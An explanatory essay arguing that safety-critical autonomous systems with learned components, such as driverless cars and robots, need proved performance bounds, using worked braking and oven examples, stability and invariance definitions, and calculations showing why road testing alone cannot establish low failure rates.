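# Why safety-critical autonomous systems with learned components need guaranteed performance bounds

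## Control loops and the learned components placed in them

An autonomous system, such as a driverless car, drone or household robot, senses its surroundings and acts on them without a person choosing each action. Engineers once wrote most of the software that controls these machines by hand, starting from equations of motion, but they now fit more and more of it to data. Using control theory, the mathematics of making machines behave as intended, engineers can prove limits on how far a system will stray or how badly it will perform, given stated assumptions. These limits are called guaranteed performance bounds. Software fitted to data often lacks these proofs, and many control researchers hold that a machine whose failure can kill people should not run without them.

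### The loop

A control loop consists of a plant and a controller that act on each other. The plant is the physical system under control, and the controller, or policy, is the rule for choosing the next action. El Mabsout (2022), in *Survey on safe robot control via learning*, introduces the idea with a kitchen oven. The oven is the plant, and its temperature is its state, meaning the quantities that determine what it will do next for a given action. A thermometer is the sensor, and the controller turns its reading into a heater setting. The loop is "closed" because each heater setting changes the oven's temperature, and so changes the next reading the controller receives. Opening the oven door is a disturbance, meaning an influence on the plant that does not come from the controller.

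Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial from October 2026 that looks back on ten years of conference sessions, write the same loop for any plant:

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ)

yₖ = h(xₖ, vₖ)

uₖ = π(yₖ)

Here k counts time steps. The function f takes the present state x, the action u and the disturbance w, and gives the next state. The function h gives the measurement y, which carries sensor noise v. The policy π closes the loop by turning the measurement into an action. (Where the sensors reveal the whole state, π can act on x directly.)

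Designers don't know f exactly, so they use a model of it. The model error is the difference between what the model predicts and what the plant does. Schoellig and colleagues include this error in w, alongside gusts and bumps, which is convenient because decades of theory about disturbances then apply to it. But this grouping obscures the fact that the size of a model error can depend on the state the controller has put the plant in, whereas a gust arrives whatever the controller does.

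A system is safety-critical when its failure can cause death, injury or serious damage. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, a 2026 survey, lists aerospace, road transport, robotics, chemical plants, energy networks and medical technology among the fields that use such systems. Whether a system is safety-critical depends on how it is used, so a pedestrian-recognition network that sorts photos would become safety-critical if a car used its output to control the brakes.

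### Where learning enters

A learned component is any part of the loop whose behaviour somebody fitted to data, and there are four usual places for one.

Perception comes first in the loop. It turns the camera's pixels into the distances a controller needs. In *VLGA*, Yao, Kurra and colleagues (2026) train a driving model to reconstruct the three-dimensional scene in front of the car, comparing its estimate for each pixel with measurements from a laser scanner. When a component like this is wrong, even a controller that works correctly is responding to an inaccurate picture of the road.

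Learning can also supply the dynamics model. In a tutorial, Schoellig and colleagues describe a car crossing bumpy ground with an unknown height profile. A statistical model estimates the profile from noisy measurements, the slope of the estimate enters the car's equations of motion, and the controller plans with the result. In designs of this kind, the engineer often keeps the physics equations that are trustworthy and uses learning to fit only the remainder. The example also shows that the model's predictions depend heavily on the engineer's prior choices. Over a stretch with no measurements, a model with the right periodic structure still predicts the bumps well, while one with the wrong structure can be both mistaken and overconfident.

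The largest step is to learn the policy itself. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, collects a numerical reward and adjusts the policy towards higher reward; in imitation learning, it copies recorded demonstrations. Both methods now produce policies that map camera images to actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) surveys the leading family of these policies. A vision-language-action model starts as a network trained on images and text from the web, and further training on robot data teaches it to output motor commands. It takes in camera images, an instruction in ordinary language and, on a robot arm, the joint positions, and it outputs a short sequence of future actions called a chunk. Chunks help because large models compute only a few times a second, while the robot needs commands tens of times a second. However, they also make control worse, because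 the robot spends part of each chunk acting on an old image.

The driving model in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) reads a camera image, the vehicle's state and a navigation instruction. A small network at its output produces a throttle setting between 0 and 1 and a steering command between −1 and 1. The model uses no equation of motion to get from the image to these commands. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a robot system built around one learned policy and entered in a simulated housework competition. Its developers handed 14 of the tasks to an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model, because the agent could solve some tasks that the learned policy could not.

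The older approach to autonomous driving uses separate modules to perceive, predict, plan and control. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) grant that each module has a clear objective and that its failures are comparatively easy to understand. But they object that a perception module can improve its detection score without helping the planner, and that the planner may never receive information that was present in the original image. Training the whole chain for the final driving task removes some of this waste. Carmakers are persuaded enough to buy such systems. In *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars*, Lambert (2026) reported in September that Mercedes-Benz will put the driving software of the British company Wayve into production cars within two years.

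In tuning, the most modest use of learning, the engineer keeps a conventional controller and lets an algorithm choose its settings. In a demonstration by Schoellig and colleagues, the algorithm tunes a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. It adjusts a single gain, which sets how strongly the controller responds to an error. Each trial uses 30 seconds of data. The algorithm fits a statistical model of how performance depends on the gain, picks the most promising gain to try next, and comes close to the best value after five iterations.

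### A score on data and a proof about a plant

Learning is attractive because a model trained on enough examples may handle things nobody can write differential equations for, such as a crumpled shirt or a junction with two cyclists and a delivery van. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, connect the growing reliance on learning to plants whose dynamics are increasingly hard to describe analytically.

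The evidence for such a model is its benchmark score. The policy in KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) has 68 million parameters, drives from cameras alone, and was evaluated on six benchmarks. Yao and colleagues report a driving score of 79.08 on a simulated test called Bench2Drive, 0.71 above the best earlier model of the same family. These are real achievements, but the scores are averages over particular collections of scenes, and they can fail to predict behaviour outside those collections. Kadam and Parsa describe two robot models that succeed in over 90% of trials on a standard simulated benchmark but drop to 0% when the objects start slightly away from their training positions.

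A proof can support a control-theoretic design, as the oven example shows. Suppose the oven settles at 20 °C with the heater off and at 300 °C with it fully on, and that the settling temperature rises linearly with heater power. To reach 200 °C, El Mabsout's controller sets the heater to (200 − 20)/(300 − 20), or about 64% of full power. By Newton's law of cooling, the gap between the oven's current and settling temperatures shrinks at a rate proportional to its size. After time t, the gap is e^(−kt) times its initial size, where k is a positive constant of the oven. This proves that the temperature converges to 200 °C from any starting point, including the infinitely many that nobody will ever test.

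If the heater ages until full power reaches only 250 °C, the same 64% setting heats the oven to about 168 °C. The proof is still valid, but it describes the oven before the heater aged. This controller doesn't use the thermometer reading, so it can't detect the shortfall. A controller that used the reading would do better, but a proof about it would also need assumptions about the thermometer and how much heat the heater can still produce.

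A proof that a controller is safe depends on assumptions that still have to be validated. If the proof relies on a model of a heater, for example, somebody has to measure the heater. El Mabsout makes the same point about a car's brake controller, whose verification needs a model accurate enough to support the guarantee. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* therefore seems to overstate the case when it credits formal methods with removing the need for costly validation after the design is finished. Proofs have also been hard to obtain. According to Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022) in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, engineers long had to construct certificates, the mathematical objects that provide such proofs, by hand for each system, with a good deal of intuition and luck.

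Schoellig and colleagues show the gap in a table that lists how each family of learning-based methods represents its errors and what closed-loop guarantee can result. A linear model fitted by regression comes with bounds on its coefficients, which a designer can use to guarantee stability despite the remaining error. A controller tuned by trial keeps whatever properties its structure had. According to the table, model-free reinforcement learning, which trains a policy without building a model of the plant, does not model its errors explicitly, and its entry under guarantees is "none intrinsic".

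"None" refers to proof, so a method without a guarantee can still perform superbly. The tutorial cites drone racing and four-legged walking among the successes of reinforcement learning. "Intrinsic" does not rule out a guarantee that a designer adds from outside, for instance with a module that checks each action before the plant receives it. The tutorial also warns that where stability guarantees do exist, they hold only under their respective assumptions. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026) calls the same problem in large robot models the "Safety and Verification Gap" and attributes it to a mismatch between how developers train these models and what physical machines require.

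Many industrial controllers contain no model of the plant they control, and experts tune them by hand, so a conventional controller does not necessarily come with a proof of its performance. A learned model can be used in such a proof if there is a trustworthy bound on its error. Whether a system with a learned component can have a performance guarantee therefore depends largely on whether anyone can supply that bound.

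### A car that has to stop

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) approaches a stationary obstacle. A learned model estimates the deceleration the brakes can give on this road, and the controller applies full braking at the last moment that would still stop the car in time if the estimate is correct. Ignoring reaction time, the stopping distance from speed v at constant deceleration a is v²/(2a).

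If the model estimates a deceleration of 8 m/s², the controller computes a stopping distance of 400/16 = 25 m and starts braking 25 m from the obstacle. If the road is damp and the brakes can deliver only 6 m/s², the car needs 400/12 = 33.3 m to stop, so it reaches the obstacle at 10 m/s, half its original speed. Feedback can't prevent this. The controller can measure the weak deceleration as soon as braking begins, but the brakes are already fully on. The car passed the last point where it could have stopped in time about eight metres before it began braking, while it was still on a clear road and breaking no rule.

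A model with an average error of 0.3 m/s² over thousands of recorded stops can still be wrong by 2 m/s² on this stretch. It would help to know instead that the brakes give at least 6 m/s² on every road where the car operates. A controller that always starts braking with at least 33.3 m left would then always stop in time, whatever the model estimates, although it would brake 8.3 m earlier than necessary on roads that allow 8 m/s². This guarantee holds only if the assumption about the brakes is true. On ice that allows 2 m/s², the car needs 100 m to stop.

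*Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025), a paper on certifying controllers fitted to data, starts from the general claim that many control tasks are critical, so policies learned from data need safety and performance guarantees before deployment. The argument for requiring these guarantees rests on five premises.

1. A guaranteed bound is a definite thing, a proved statement about the closed loop under written assumptions, and it differs in kind from a good record.
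2. Testing alone cannot supply such a statement at the level of reliability that safety-critical systems need.
3. A model error that looks small on data can grow inside a control loop until the plant becomes unstable, and even controllers designed to be optimal or to adapt have lost their guarantees in this way.
4. Engineers can put a trustworthy limit on the error of a learned model, and can prove useful properties of learned controllers and perception.
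5. The control architecture is the right place to enforce safety, through a filter or monitor that constrains the learned component while the system runs.

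## What a guaranteed performance bound is

Control engineers use "guarantee" for several different claims about a closed loop, and a system can satisfy one while failing another. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) defines a guarantee broadly as a falsifiable property of a deployed system, derived from a theorem or a computation. A falsifiable property is one that some observation could prove wrong, and the kinds of guarantee differ mostly in which observation would do so.

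### Stability

Stability concerns an equilibrium, a state in which the plant stays if nothing disturbs it, such as a car driving along the centre of its lane. Write x̄ for the equilibrium and ‖xₖ − x̄‖ for the distance from it at time step k. Schoellig and colleagues call the equilibrium stable if every trajectory that starts close enough to it satisfies

‖xₖ − x̄‖ ≤ γ(‖x₀ − x̄‖) for all k ≥ 0,

where γ is a continuous function that starts at zero and increases. A small initial error then stays small, though it need not disappear. For asymptotic stability it must disappear:

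‖xₖ − x̄‖ ≤ β(‖x₀ − x̄‖, k),

where β increases with the initial error and shrinks to zero as k grows.

Suppose a steering controller halves the car's offset from the lane centre at every step, so that xₖ₊₁ = 0.5xₖ. Here β is 0.5ᵏ times the initial offset, and a car that starts 0.8 m off centre is 0.1 m off after three steps. Most plants have no such formula for their trajectories. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way around this in the 1890s. The engineer looks for a function V that is zero at the equilibrium and grows with distance from it, much as energy does, and checks how V changes over a single step:

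V(xₖ₊₁) − V(xₖ) ≤ −α(‖xₖ − x̄‖),

where α is positive everywhere except at zero. If this holds throughout a region around the equilibrium, V keeps falling along every trajectory that starts near enough, and the state has to approach x̄. (If the engineer can show only that V never rises, the result is plain stability.) For the steering car V = x² works, because each step cuts x² to a quarter. A condition on single steps thus replaces a check of infinitely many trajectories.

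For safety, a specific bound β matters much more than a claim of asymptotic stability alone. An engineer who claims only asymptotic stability is claiming that some β exists, which no finite test drive could refute. If the engineer specifies β, a single measurement that exceeds it is enough to show that the bound is wrong.

### Stability under disturbance

The definitions so far set the disturbance w to zero, which no road does. Input-to-state stability allows for it:

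‖xₖ − x̄‖ ≤ β(‖x₀ − x̄‖, k) + γ(sup ‖wⱼ‖), with the supremum over 0 ≤ j < k.

The left side is the car's current distance from equilibrium. The β term is what remains of its initial error, and it fades with time. The expression inside γ is the size of the largest disturbance so far, which γ converts into a distance. The γ term doesn't fade, so the state ends up near the equilibrium but may not reach it. With no disturbance, the γ term vanishes and the bound reduces to asymptotic stability. The Lyapunov condition similarly now allows V to rise by an amount that depends on the size of w, but far from equilibrium the decrease outweighs the rise.

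Suppose gusts push the steering car sideways by up to 0.1 m per step. The controller halves the offset at each step, so the latest gust contributes at most 0.1 m, the one before it 0.05 m, and the one before that 0.025 m, and the total never exceeds 0.2 m. With a weaker controller that removes only a tenth of the offset at each step, the limit is 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 m. Both loops are input-to-state stable, but a car 1.8 m wide in a 3.5 m lane has only 0.85 m to spare on each side, so the second car can leave its lane. To use input-to-state stability to show that a car stays in its lane, an engineer needs numerical values for γ and the bound on w.

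Since w includes model error, γ also converts a bound on a learned component's error into a distance on the road. (Contraction, which compares any two trajectories with each other, leads to bounds of a similar shape.)

### Safety as an invariant set

Safety requirements usually take the form of constraints on the state and the action, such as a speed limit or a minimum distance. A system can satisfy all of them now and still be unable to avoid violating one later, so satisfying them at a given moment does not make it safe. Suppose the braking car is 30 m from the obstacle and moving at 20 m/s, with brakes that can slow it by at most 6 m/s². It is within the speed limit and has touched nothing, but it needs 33.3 m to stop. Even if it brakes fully from this moment, it will satisfy every constraint for a little over two seconds and then hit the obstacle at about 6.3 m/s.

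What the engineer needs is a set of states from which the car can always stay out of trouble. Let d be the distance to the obstacle and v the speed, and let S be the set of states with

d ≥ v²/12,

which means that the remaining distance is at least the stopping distance at 6 m/s². Consider the margin d − v²/12. While the car brakes with deceleration a, the distance d shrinks at rate v and the stopping distance v²/12 shrinks at rate va/6. If a is at least 6, the stopping distance shrinks at least as fast as the distance to the obstacle, and the margin can't fall. A car that starts in S, and brakes fully as soon as its margin reaches zero, therefore stays in S until it stands still.

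A set with this property is forward invariant, meaning that every closed-loop trajectory that starts inside it stays inside. If the set also lies within the constraints, the closed loop is safe from every state in it. When the controller is not yet fixed, engineers call a set control invariant if every state in it has some permitted action that keeps the plant inside. On the edge of S that action is full braking, and a safety filter enforces it on a learned policy. Robust invariance requires trajectories to stay inside the set under every disturbance within a stated bound, such as a ≥ 6.

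A learned model that estimates a braking deceleration of 8 m/s² gives a different set, d ≥ v²/16, which includes the state with 30 m left at 20 m/s. This set isn't invariant for this car, because its brakes are weaker than the model estimates.

A system can be safe or stable without being both. In a version of the oven example, El Mabsout calls the oven safe if its temperature always stays below 400 °F and stable if the temperature converges to 200 °F. An oven that heats to 420 °F and then settles at 200 °F is stable but unsafe, and it may have ruined its own components. *Universal Formula Families for Safe Stabilization of Single-Input Nonlinear Systems* (2026) includes a simulation with two state variables in which a standard stabilising formula drives the state out of the permitted region. Two controllers that combine the stabilising condition with a safety condition keep the state inside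 the region and still bring it towards the equilibrium, so both properties were achievable in that case. The properties overlap for some machines, such as a Segway, which throws its rider off if it loses stability.

A system can be safe because it does nothing, like a parked car or an oven that never switches on. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the term passive safety for a system that remains safe if it performs no actions, and lists it separately from liveness, the requirement that something good eventually happens. An aircraft in flight doesn't have passive safety. For a delivery robot, passive safety is easy to achieve but worthless alone, so a useful specification has to pair a safety guarantee with one about progress or performance.

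### Bounds on error and cost

A performance guarantee can be stated as a limit on how far the plant may stray from its intended path. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues argue for this in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, because a stable car can still swerve out of its lane before it recovers. They define the nominal trajectory as the one the plant would follow if every component worked perfectly, and the deviation as the largest distance between the actual and nominal trajectories at any step up to a horizon H. The system is safe if this deviation stays below a chosen limit for every trajectory that the imperfect components could produce. They also propose tracking a set of possible states over time and bounding the set's diameter, because a controller that can't distinguish between many distant possible states is a hazard even if the true state is fine.

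A deviation estimated from simulations can be close in value to an upper bound derived by proof, but only the upper bound rules out a larger deviation in a run that nobody simulated.

When disturbances are random, engineers often bound an average cost instead. Let ℓ(x) be the cost of spending one step in state x, and suppose that V changes over each step by at most −ℓ(xₖ) + c in expectation, for some constant c. When this inequality is summed over N steps, the intermediate values of V cancel. Since V is never negative, the average expected cost per step is at most c + V(x₀)/N, which approaches c as N grows. For the steering car, with independent gusts that average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.1 m, taking V = x² gives ℓ = 0.75x² and c = 0.01. The long-run mean square offset is then at most 0.0133 m², equivalent to a typical offset of about 12 cm. If gusts can be arbitrarily strong,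 however rarely, the car will still eventually leave its lane.

### Guarantees with a probability attached

Under a common form of probabilistic guarantee, the state remains in S for the next N steps with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of steps matters as much as δ. If a controller acts ten times a second, an hour of driving contains 36,000 steps. A proved chance of leaving S of at most one in a million per step then gives a bound of 3.6% for the hour, which is too high for a passenger car.

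The meaning of δ also depends on what is random. If the gusts are random, each trip is a new draw. But in many guarantees for learned models, the randomness is in the data used to fit or calibrate the model, and δ is the chance of having collected a misleading sample. An engineer who collected one may have a controller that fails on every trip, even though the guarantee was correct as stated.

The usual requirement in safe reinforcement learning is weaker. The designer assigns a cost to each unsafe step and requires the expected total to stay within a budget d:

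E[Σ c(xₖ, uₖ)] ≤ d.

A decision problem with this kind of limit is called a constrained Markov decision process. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give an example of what the limit allows. A policy incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, although one episode in ten costs four times the budget. Assigning a high cost to disasters doesn't solve the problem. If a designer sets the cost of a crash at 1,000, a budget of 25 still permits one crash every 40 trips on average. *SteinGate* (2026) criticizes expected-cost limits for this reason, because they let a policy offset rare catastrophes with many safe runs.

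Tetteh and Fleming trained policies with five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks, ran each finished policy for 100 episodes, and averaged the cost of the worst ten. These averages were between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of the policies also exceeded the budget on average, so their mean cost was enough to reveal the problem. But on the easiest task, an algorithm called CPO had a mean cost of 19, which was within the budget, while its worst ten episodes averaged 139. CPO also earned a return of only 2.9, compared with about 25 for three of its rivals, so it was unsafe in its worst episodes even though it had nearly stopped doing the task. In further navigation tests, stricter constraints pushed returns towards zero without bringing the cost of the worst episodes within budget. On simulated walking and running tasks, several methods did control the cost of the worst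 episodes and kept their returns.

An expected-cost limit can average over starting states as well as chance, and *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) points out that this lets particular states remain unsafe. A car could meet such a limit even if it failed every time at one rare junction. A stricter alternative is to require the limit to hold with probability one. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) compares the two in a toy problem where an agent can keep moving left, collecting reward and damage as it goes. With a probability-one limit of 5, the best policy incurs exactly 5 units of damage every time. If only the expected damage is limited to 5, the best policy moves left with probability 5/6 at each turn, and about one episode in six ends with 10 units or more.

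An expected-cost limit is also often only a training target rather than a guarantee. Tetteh and Fleming note that the common method of enforcing it, adding a cost penalty to the reward, does not ensure that a neural-network policy keeps even its average cost within the limit.

### What every guarantee assumes

Engineers prove these statements about a model. According to Li and colleagues, the real system also has the proven property if the assumptions linking the model to the system and its surroundings hold. If an assumption fails, as it did when the oven's heater aged, the proof no longer guarantees that the real system has the property. The guarantee that a car travelling at 20 m/s will stop in time if it brakes with at least 33.3 m left depends on six such assumptions.

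| Assumption | In the braking guarantee | A way for it to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Plant model | The road is level and the car stops within v²/(2a) | A 5% downhill slope takes about 0.5 m/s² off the deceleration, and the car needs about 36 m |
| Disturbance bound | The brakes always give at least 6 m/s² | Ice allows 2 m/s², and the car needs 100 m |
| State estimate | The measured speed and distance are correct | The car is doing 25 m/s when the estimate is 20 m/s, and it needs 52 m |
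| Written specification | The car must not touch the obstacle | The car stops a centimetre from a pedestrian |
| Operating domain | Obstacles stand still and come into view in time | A cyclist swerves into the lane 15 m ahead |
| Software and timing | The brakes engage as soon as the controller decides | A delay of half a second uses up 10 m |

The plant model can describe a set of systems instead of just one. The braking guarantee, for example, covers every deceleration from 6 m/s² upwards, so it holds for a range of cars and roads. Widening the set makes the assumption easier to satisfy but requires a more cautious controller.

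Learned perception most threatens the assumption about the state estimate. The speed error in the table is 20% of the true speed, the error Xu and colleagues use to illustrate how a neural network's mistakes spread through a control loop. They also question the assumption about timing, because caches and shared memory make a control task's running time vary considerably, with rare runs far slower than the rest. They assume that the software meets at least m of any k consecutive deadlines, rather than all of them, and compute how far the plant can deviate as a result. This weaker assumption is more likely to hold on a real computer.

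Some theorems have assumptions that are close to their conclusions. *Dynamic Constraint Reconstruction Based Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2026) proves that a robot arm never violates its joint limits. The controller estimates the disturbance acting on the arm, and the theorem assumes that the arm violates no constraint in the moment after start-up before this estimate settles. The theorem is valid, but anyone who installs the arm needs another reason to believe that it is safe during that moment.

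Researchers state some kinds of assumptions more often than others. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024. Of the labels they gave the assumptions, 53.8% concerned modelling and 8.5% concerned sensing, perception and state estimation. Papers on controllers with neural networks rarely stated any assumptions about the networks. Safety was the most common guarantee, but papers stated assumptions about perception less often for safety guarantees than for feasibility or performance guarantees.

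### The objection that models are not the world

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Its radar signals were in fact reflecting off the moon. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) argues that proving the warning software correct would not have prevented the error. A correctness proof shows only that a program agrees with its specification, and here both relied on the same model of the world, which left out radar reflections from the moon. Smith would call such a result "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

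Smith adds that a specification can fail to express what its writer wanted. A program required to split a number C into A and B with A × B = C can answer 1 and 14 for 14 and still be provably correct. A column in Communications of the ACM, by the creators of a hazard-analysis method called STPA, argues that this kind of flaw dominates in practice, because in many and perhaps most software-related accidents the software was doing exactly what its requirements stated. The column gives no figures, but it cites Tony Hoare, one of the founders of program verification, who conceded in 1996 that failures of large critical programs had nearly always come from poor analysis of requirements or poor management.

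The objection is correct about what a proof is, but how much it weakens a guarantee depends on the guarantee. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) repeats the saying that all models are wrong, and warns that its own guarantees hold in the ideal model. A robust guarantee can still hold when the model is wrong, as long as the difference between model and plant stays within the stated bound. For example, an engineer can be mistaken about how brakes work and still be right that they deliver at least 6 m/s² of deceleration on the roads in question. This answers the objection for errors in the size of a modeled quantity, but not for something missing from the model altogether or for a specification that requires the wrong thing.

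Defenders of guarantees also argue that a proof makes its assumptions explicit, so other people can test them. Smith concedes much of this, since anyone who attempts a proof has to spell out the model and often finds bugs while doing so. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) requires this disclosure by defining a system as guaranteed safe only relative to a named world model, a named safety specification and a verifier that connects them. A critic can then dispute the 6 m/s² figure or measure it.

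The machine can also check some assumptions as it runs. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) proposes verifying the system at design time against a model of its environment, then using a monitor to check whether the real environment still fits that model. The monitor is useful only if a broken assumption indicates real danger. Otherwise, it will stop the machine unnecessarily. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) treats this as a condition to satisfy and gives a theorem that puts an upper limit on the chance that the system is still safe once its assumptions have failed, so a lower limit gives more assurance that an alarm indicates danger.

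A monitor must raise its alarm while there is still time to act, because a physical system can't go back and try something else. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) pairs its monitors with a fallback control and proves that the fallback still works when the alarm comes. In the braking car, a monitor would have to infer the grip before the emergency stop begins, perhaps from gentle braking a minute earlier, and that inference needs its own guarantee. A monitor can also depend on the components it watches. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that a monitor is valid only if the signals it receives represent the physical world correctly, and in a car those signals may come from the same perception network that made the mistake.

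Most importantly, a monitor can check only what somebody has written down, so the gaps that Li and colleagues found in published assumptions matter in practice. Smith sees no reason to think that a formal specification would have brought the moon to anyone's attention at Thule, and that may be right. But a proof about the whole warning system would have required a list of the objects that return radar echoes, and a reviewer could have asked what was missing from it.

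## Why testing alone cannot supply the bound

A road test exposes a car to real conditions, including ones its engineers forgot, so nobody has to list them in advance. Engineers can use the number of failures to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate, so testing does provide a kind of bound. But this limit falls slowly as the test gets longer, and the calculation relies on assumptions that systems with learned components often violate.

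### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a machine fails each trial with the same unknown probability p, and no trial affects another. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean run is unlikely, and engineers conventionally rule out every p that would have given the clean run a chance below 5%. The largest p that remains satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so

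n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Turned around, n trials without a failure give an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. (The other 5% allows for a misleading sample, as δ does in a guarantee computed from data.) After 300 emergency stops without a collision, an engineer can claim that at most one stop in 100 fails. A single collision among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

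### Required failure rates

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, applied this calculation to driverless cars. Its standard was the 2013 death rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million, the number of miles the cars would have to drive without a death to show that they meet the standard. Injuries and minor crashes are more frequent, so a test can put a bound on their rates much sooner.

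Commercial aviation has a stricter target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Strigini (2025) uses this figure as the standard example of a claim that testing can't support. At 25 mph, the death rate RAND uses equals about 270 deaths per billion hours of driving, so the aviation target is about 270 times stricter. The times below assume that the cars and aircraft never stop.

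| Required rate | Failure-free exposure for 95% confidence | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles | 1.6 million miles | 1 month with 100 cars |
| 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 2 months with 100 cars |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 12.5 years with 100 cars |
| 1 catastrophic failure per billion flight hours | 3 billion hours | About 340 years with 1,000 aircraft |

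Kalra and Paddock call their 275 million miles a lower bound, since any real fleet will eventually have a fatal crash. An engineer who wants to show that the fleet is safer than human drivers then has to compare two rates, and the comparison takes billions of miles. Suppose the fleet's true death rate λ is 20% below the human rate H. Over 5 billion miles, the human rate would produce about 54 deaths and the fleet about 43. Chance alone moves a count that averages 43 up or down by about √43, or 6.6. For 95% confidence the gap between the two counts must be 1.645 times this amount, which is 11 deaths, and 5 billion miles provides just that. In general the test needs

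n = λ(1.645/(H − λ))²

miles, so a smaller advantage takes far more driving to detect. Even after 5 billion miles, a fleet that really is 20% better has only an even chance of passing. To raise the chance to 80%, it would have to drive 11 billion miles, and with an advantage of 5% it would need 215 billion.

Young (*Automated Driving System Safety*, 2020) objects that formulas of this kind use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. Young applies an exact method to fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes and concludes that millions of miles usually suffice, although a test in Sweden, where human drivers have very few fatal crashes, would need 1.9 billion miles. Much of this disagreement seems to come from the two sides' different assumptions about how safe the fleet is. A fleet with almost no fatal crashes is easy to tell apart from human drivers, and RAND's own figure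 for a fleet with none is in the hundreds of millions of miles.

In their RAND study, Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a fleet's death rate to within 20% would require 8.8 billion miles of driving, which would take 100 cars 400 years. Derek Jones calls that fleet size silly, because 100,000 cars driven for an hour on 250 days a year would cover the distance in 14 years. His arithmetic is correct, but as Strigini replies, RAND was asking what could justify mass deployment, and a test with 100,000 cars on public roads would itself be mass deployment.

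### Older arguments about software

Butler and Finelli of NASA made the case against statistical testing in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also considered whether reliability growth models could avoid impossibly long tests. These models fit a curve to the failures that testers find and repair, then extrapolate it to the finished program. They showed that the models still need excessive amounts of testing.

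Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that one can cover for another. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But the failures may not be independent, because two teams can easily make the same mistake on the same difficult case. To show by experiment that the versions almost never fail together, testers would have to measure the same very low failure rate they were trying to avoid measuring.

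In 1993 Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked how much a test without failures should change an engineer's confidence in a system. As Strigini summarises their answer, test flights before certification add almost nothing to what an aircraft's makers could already claim. For example, suppose engineers are 90% sure that a flight-control program meets the one-in-a-billion target, and see a 10% chance that a hidden flaw makes it fail once in a million hours. A flawed program would still complete 10,000 hours of test flights without failure 99% of the time, so passing that test raises their confidence only from 90% to 90.1%. Three million hours of airline service without a failure would raise it above 99%, but the aircraft would be carrying passengers during those hours.

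Confidence after safe operation therefore depends heavily on confidence beforehand. A proof can increase that earlier confidence, but not necessarily by enough. Littlewood and Strigini also argued that the other evidence people offered for one-in-a-billion claims didn't make them plausible, and proofs are open to similar doubts. An engineer who sees one chance in a thousand that a proof rests on a false assumption, and who expects frequent failures if it does, can't claim one failure in a billion hours either.

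### The premises of the calculation

The limit of 3/n depends on the assumptions that trials are independent and that the system and its conditions do not change. Strigini accepts that these assumptions are normally false but defends the calculation as a best case, useful for exposing claims that would be too optimistic even if every assumption held.

Cars that run the same software share its flaws, so their trials aren't independent and their failures can cluster. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, seven of Waymo's driverless taxis drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area on a single day in May 2026. A month earlier, Waymo had recorded five entries into construction zones in Phoenix in one day. Trips without failures can also be repetitive. A thousand trips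 along the same roads in the same week may contain little more information than a few of them, and an engineer who counts every mile as an independent trial gets an upper limit on the failure rate that is too low.

Software updates break the assumption that the system on the road is the one that was tested. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a fault that made Waymo's cars slow or stop for a school bus and then drive on while its red lights were still flashing. The software had long included a feature for moving out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles, and it had not caused this behaviour before. Then a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus, and the old feature moved it forward. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations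 for this fault but no collisions. The miles driven before that release were evidence about a different closed-loop system, even though nobody had altered the feature that moved the cars forward.

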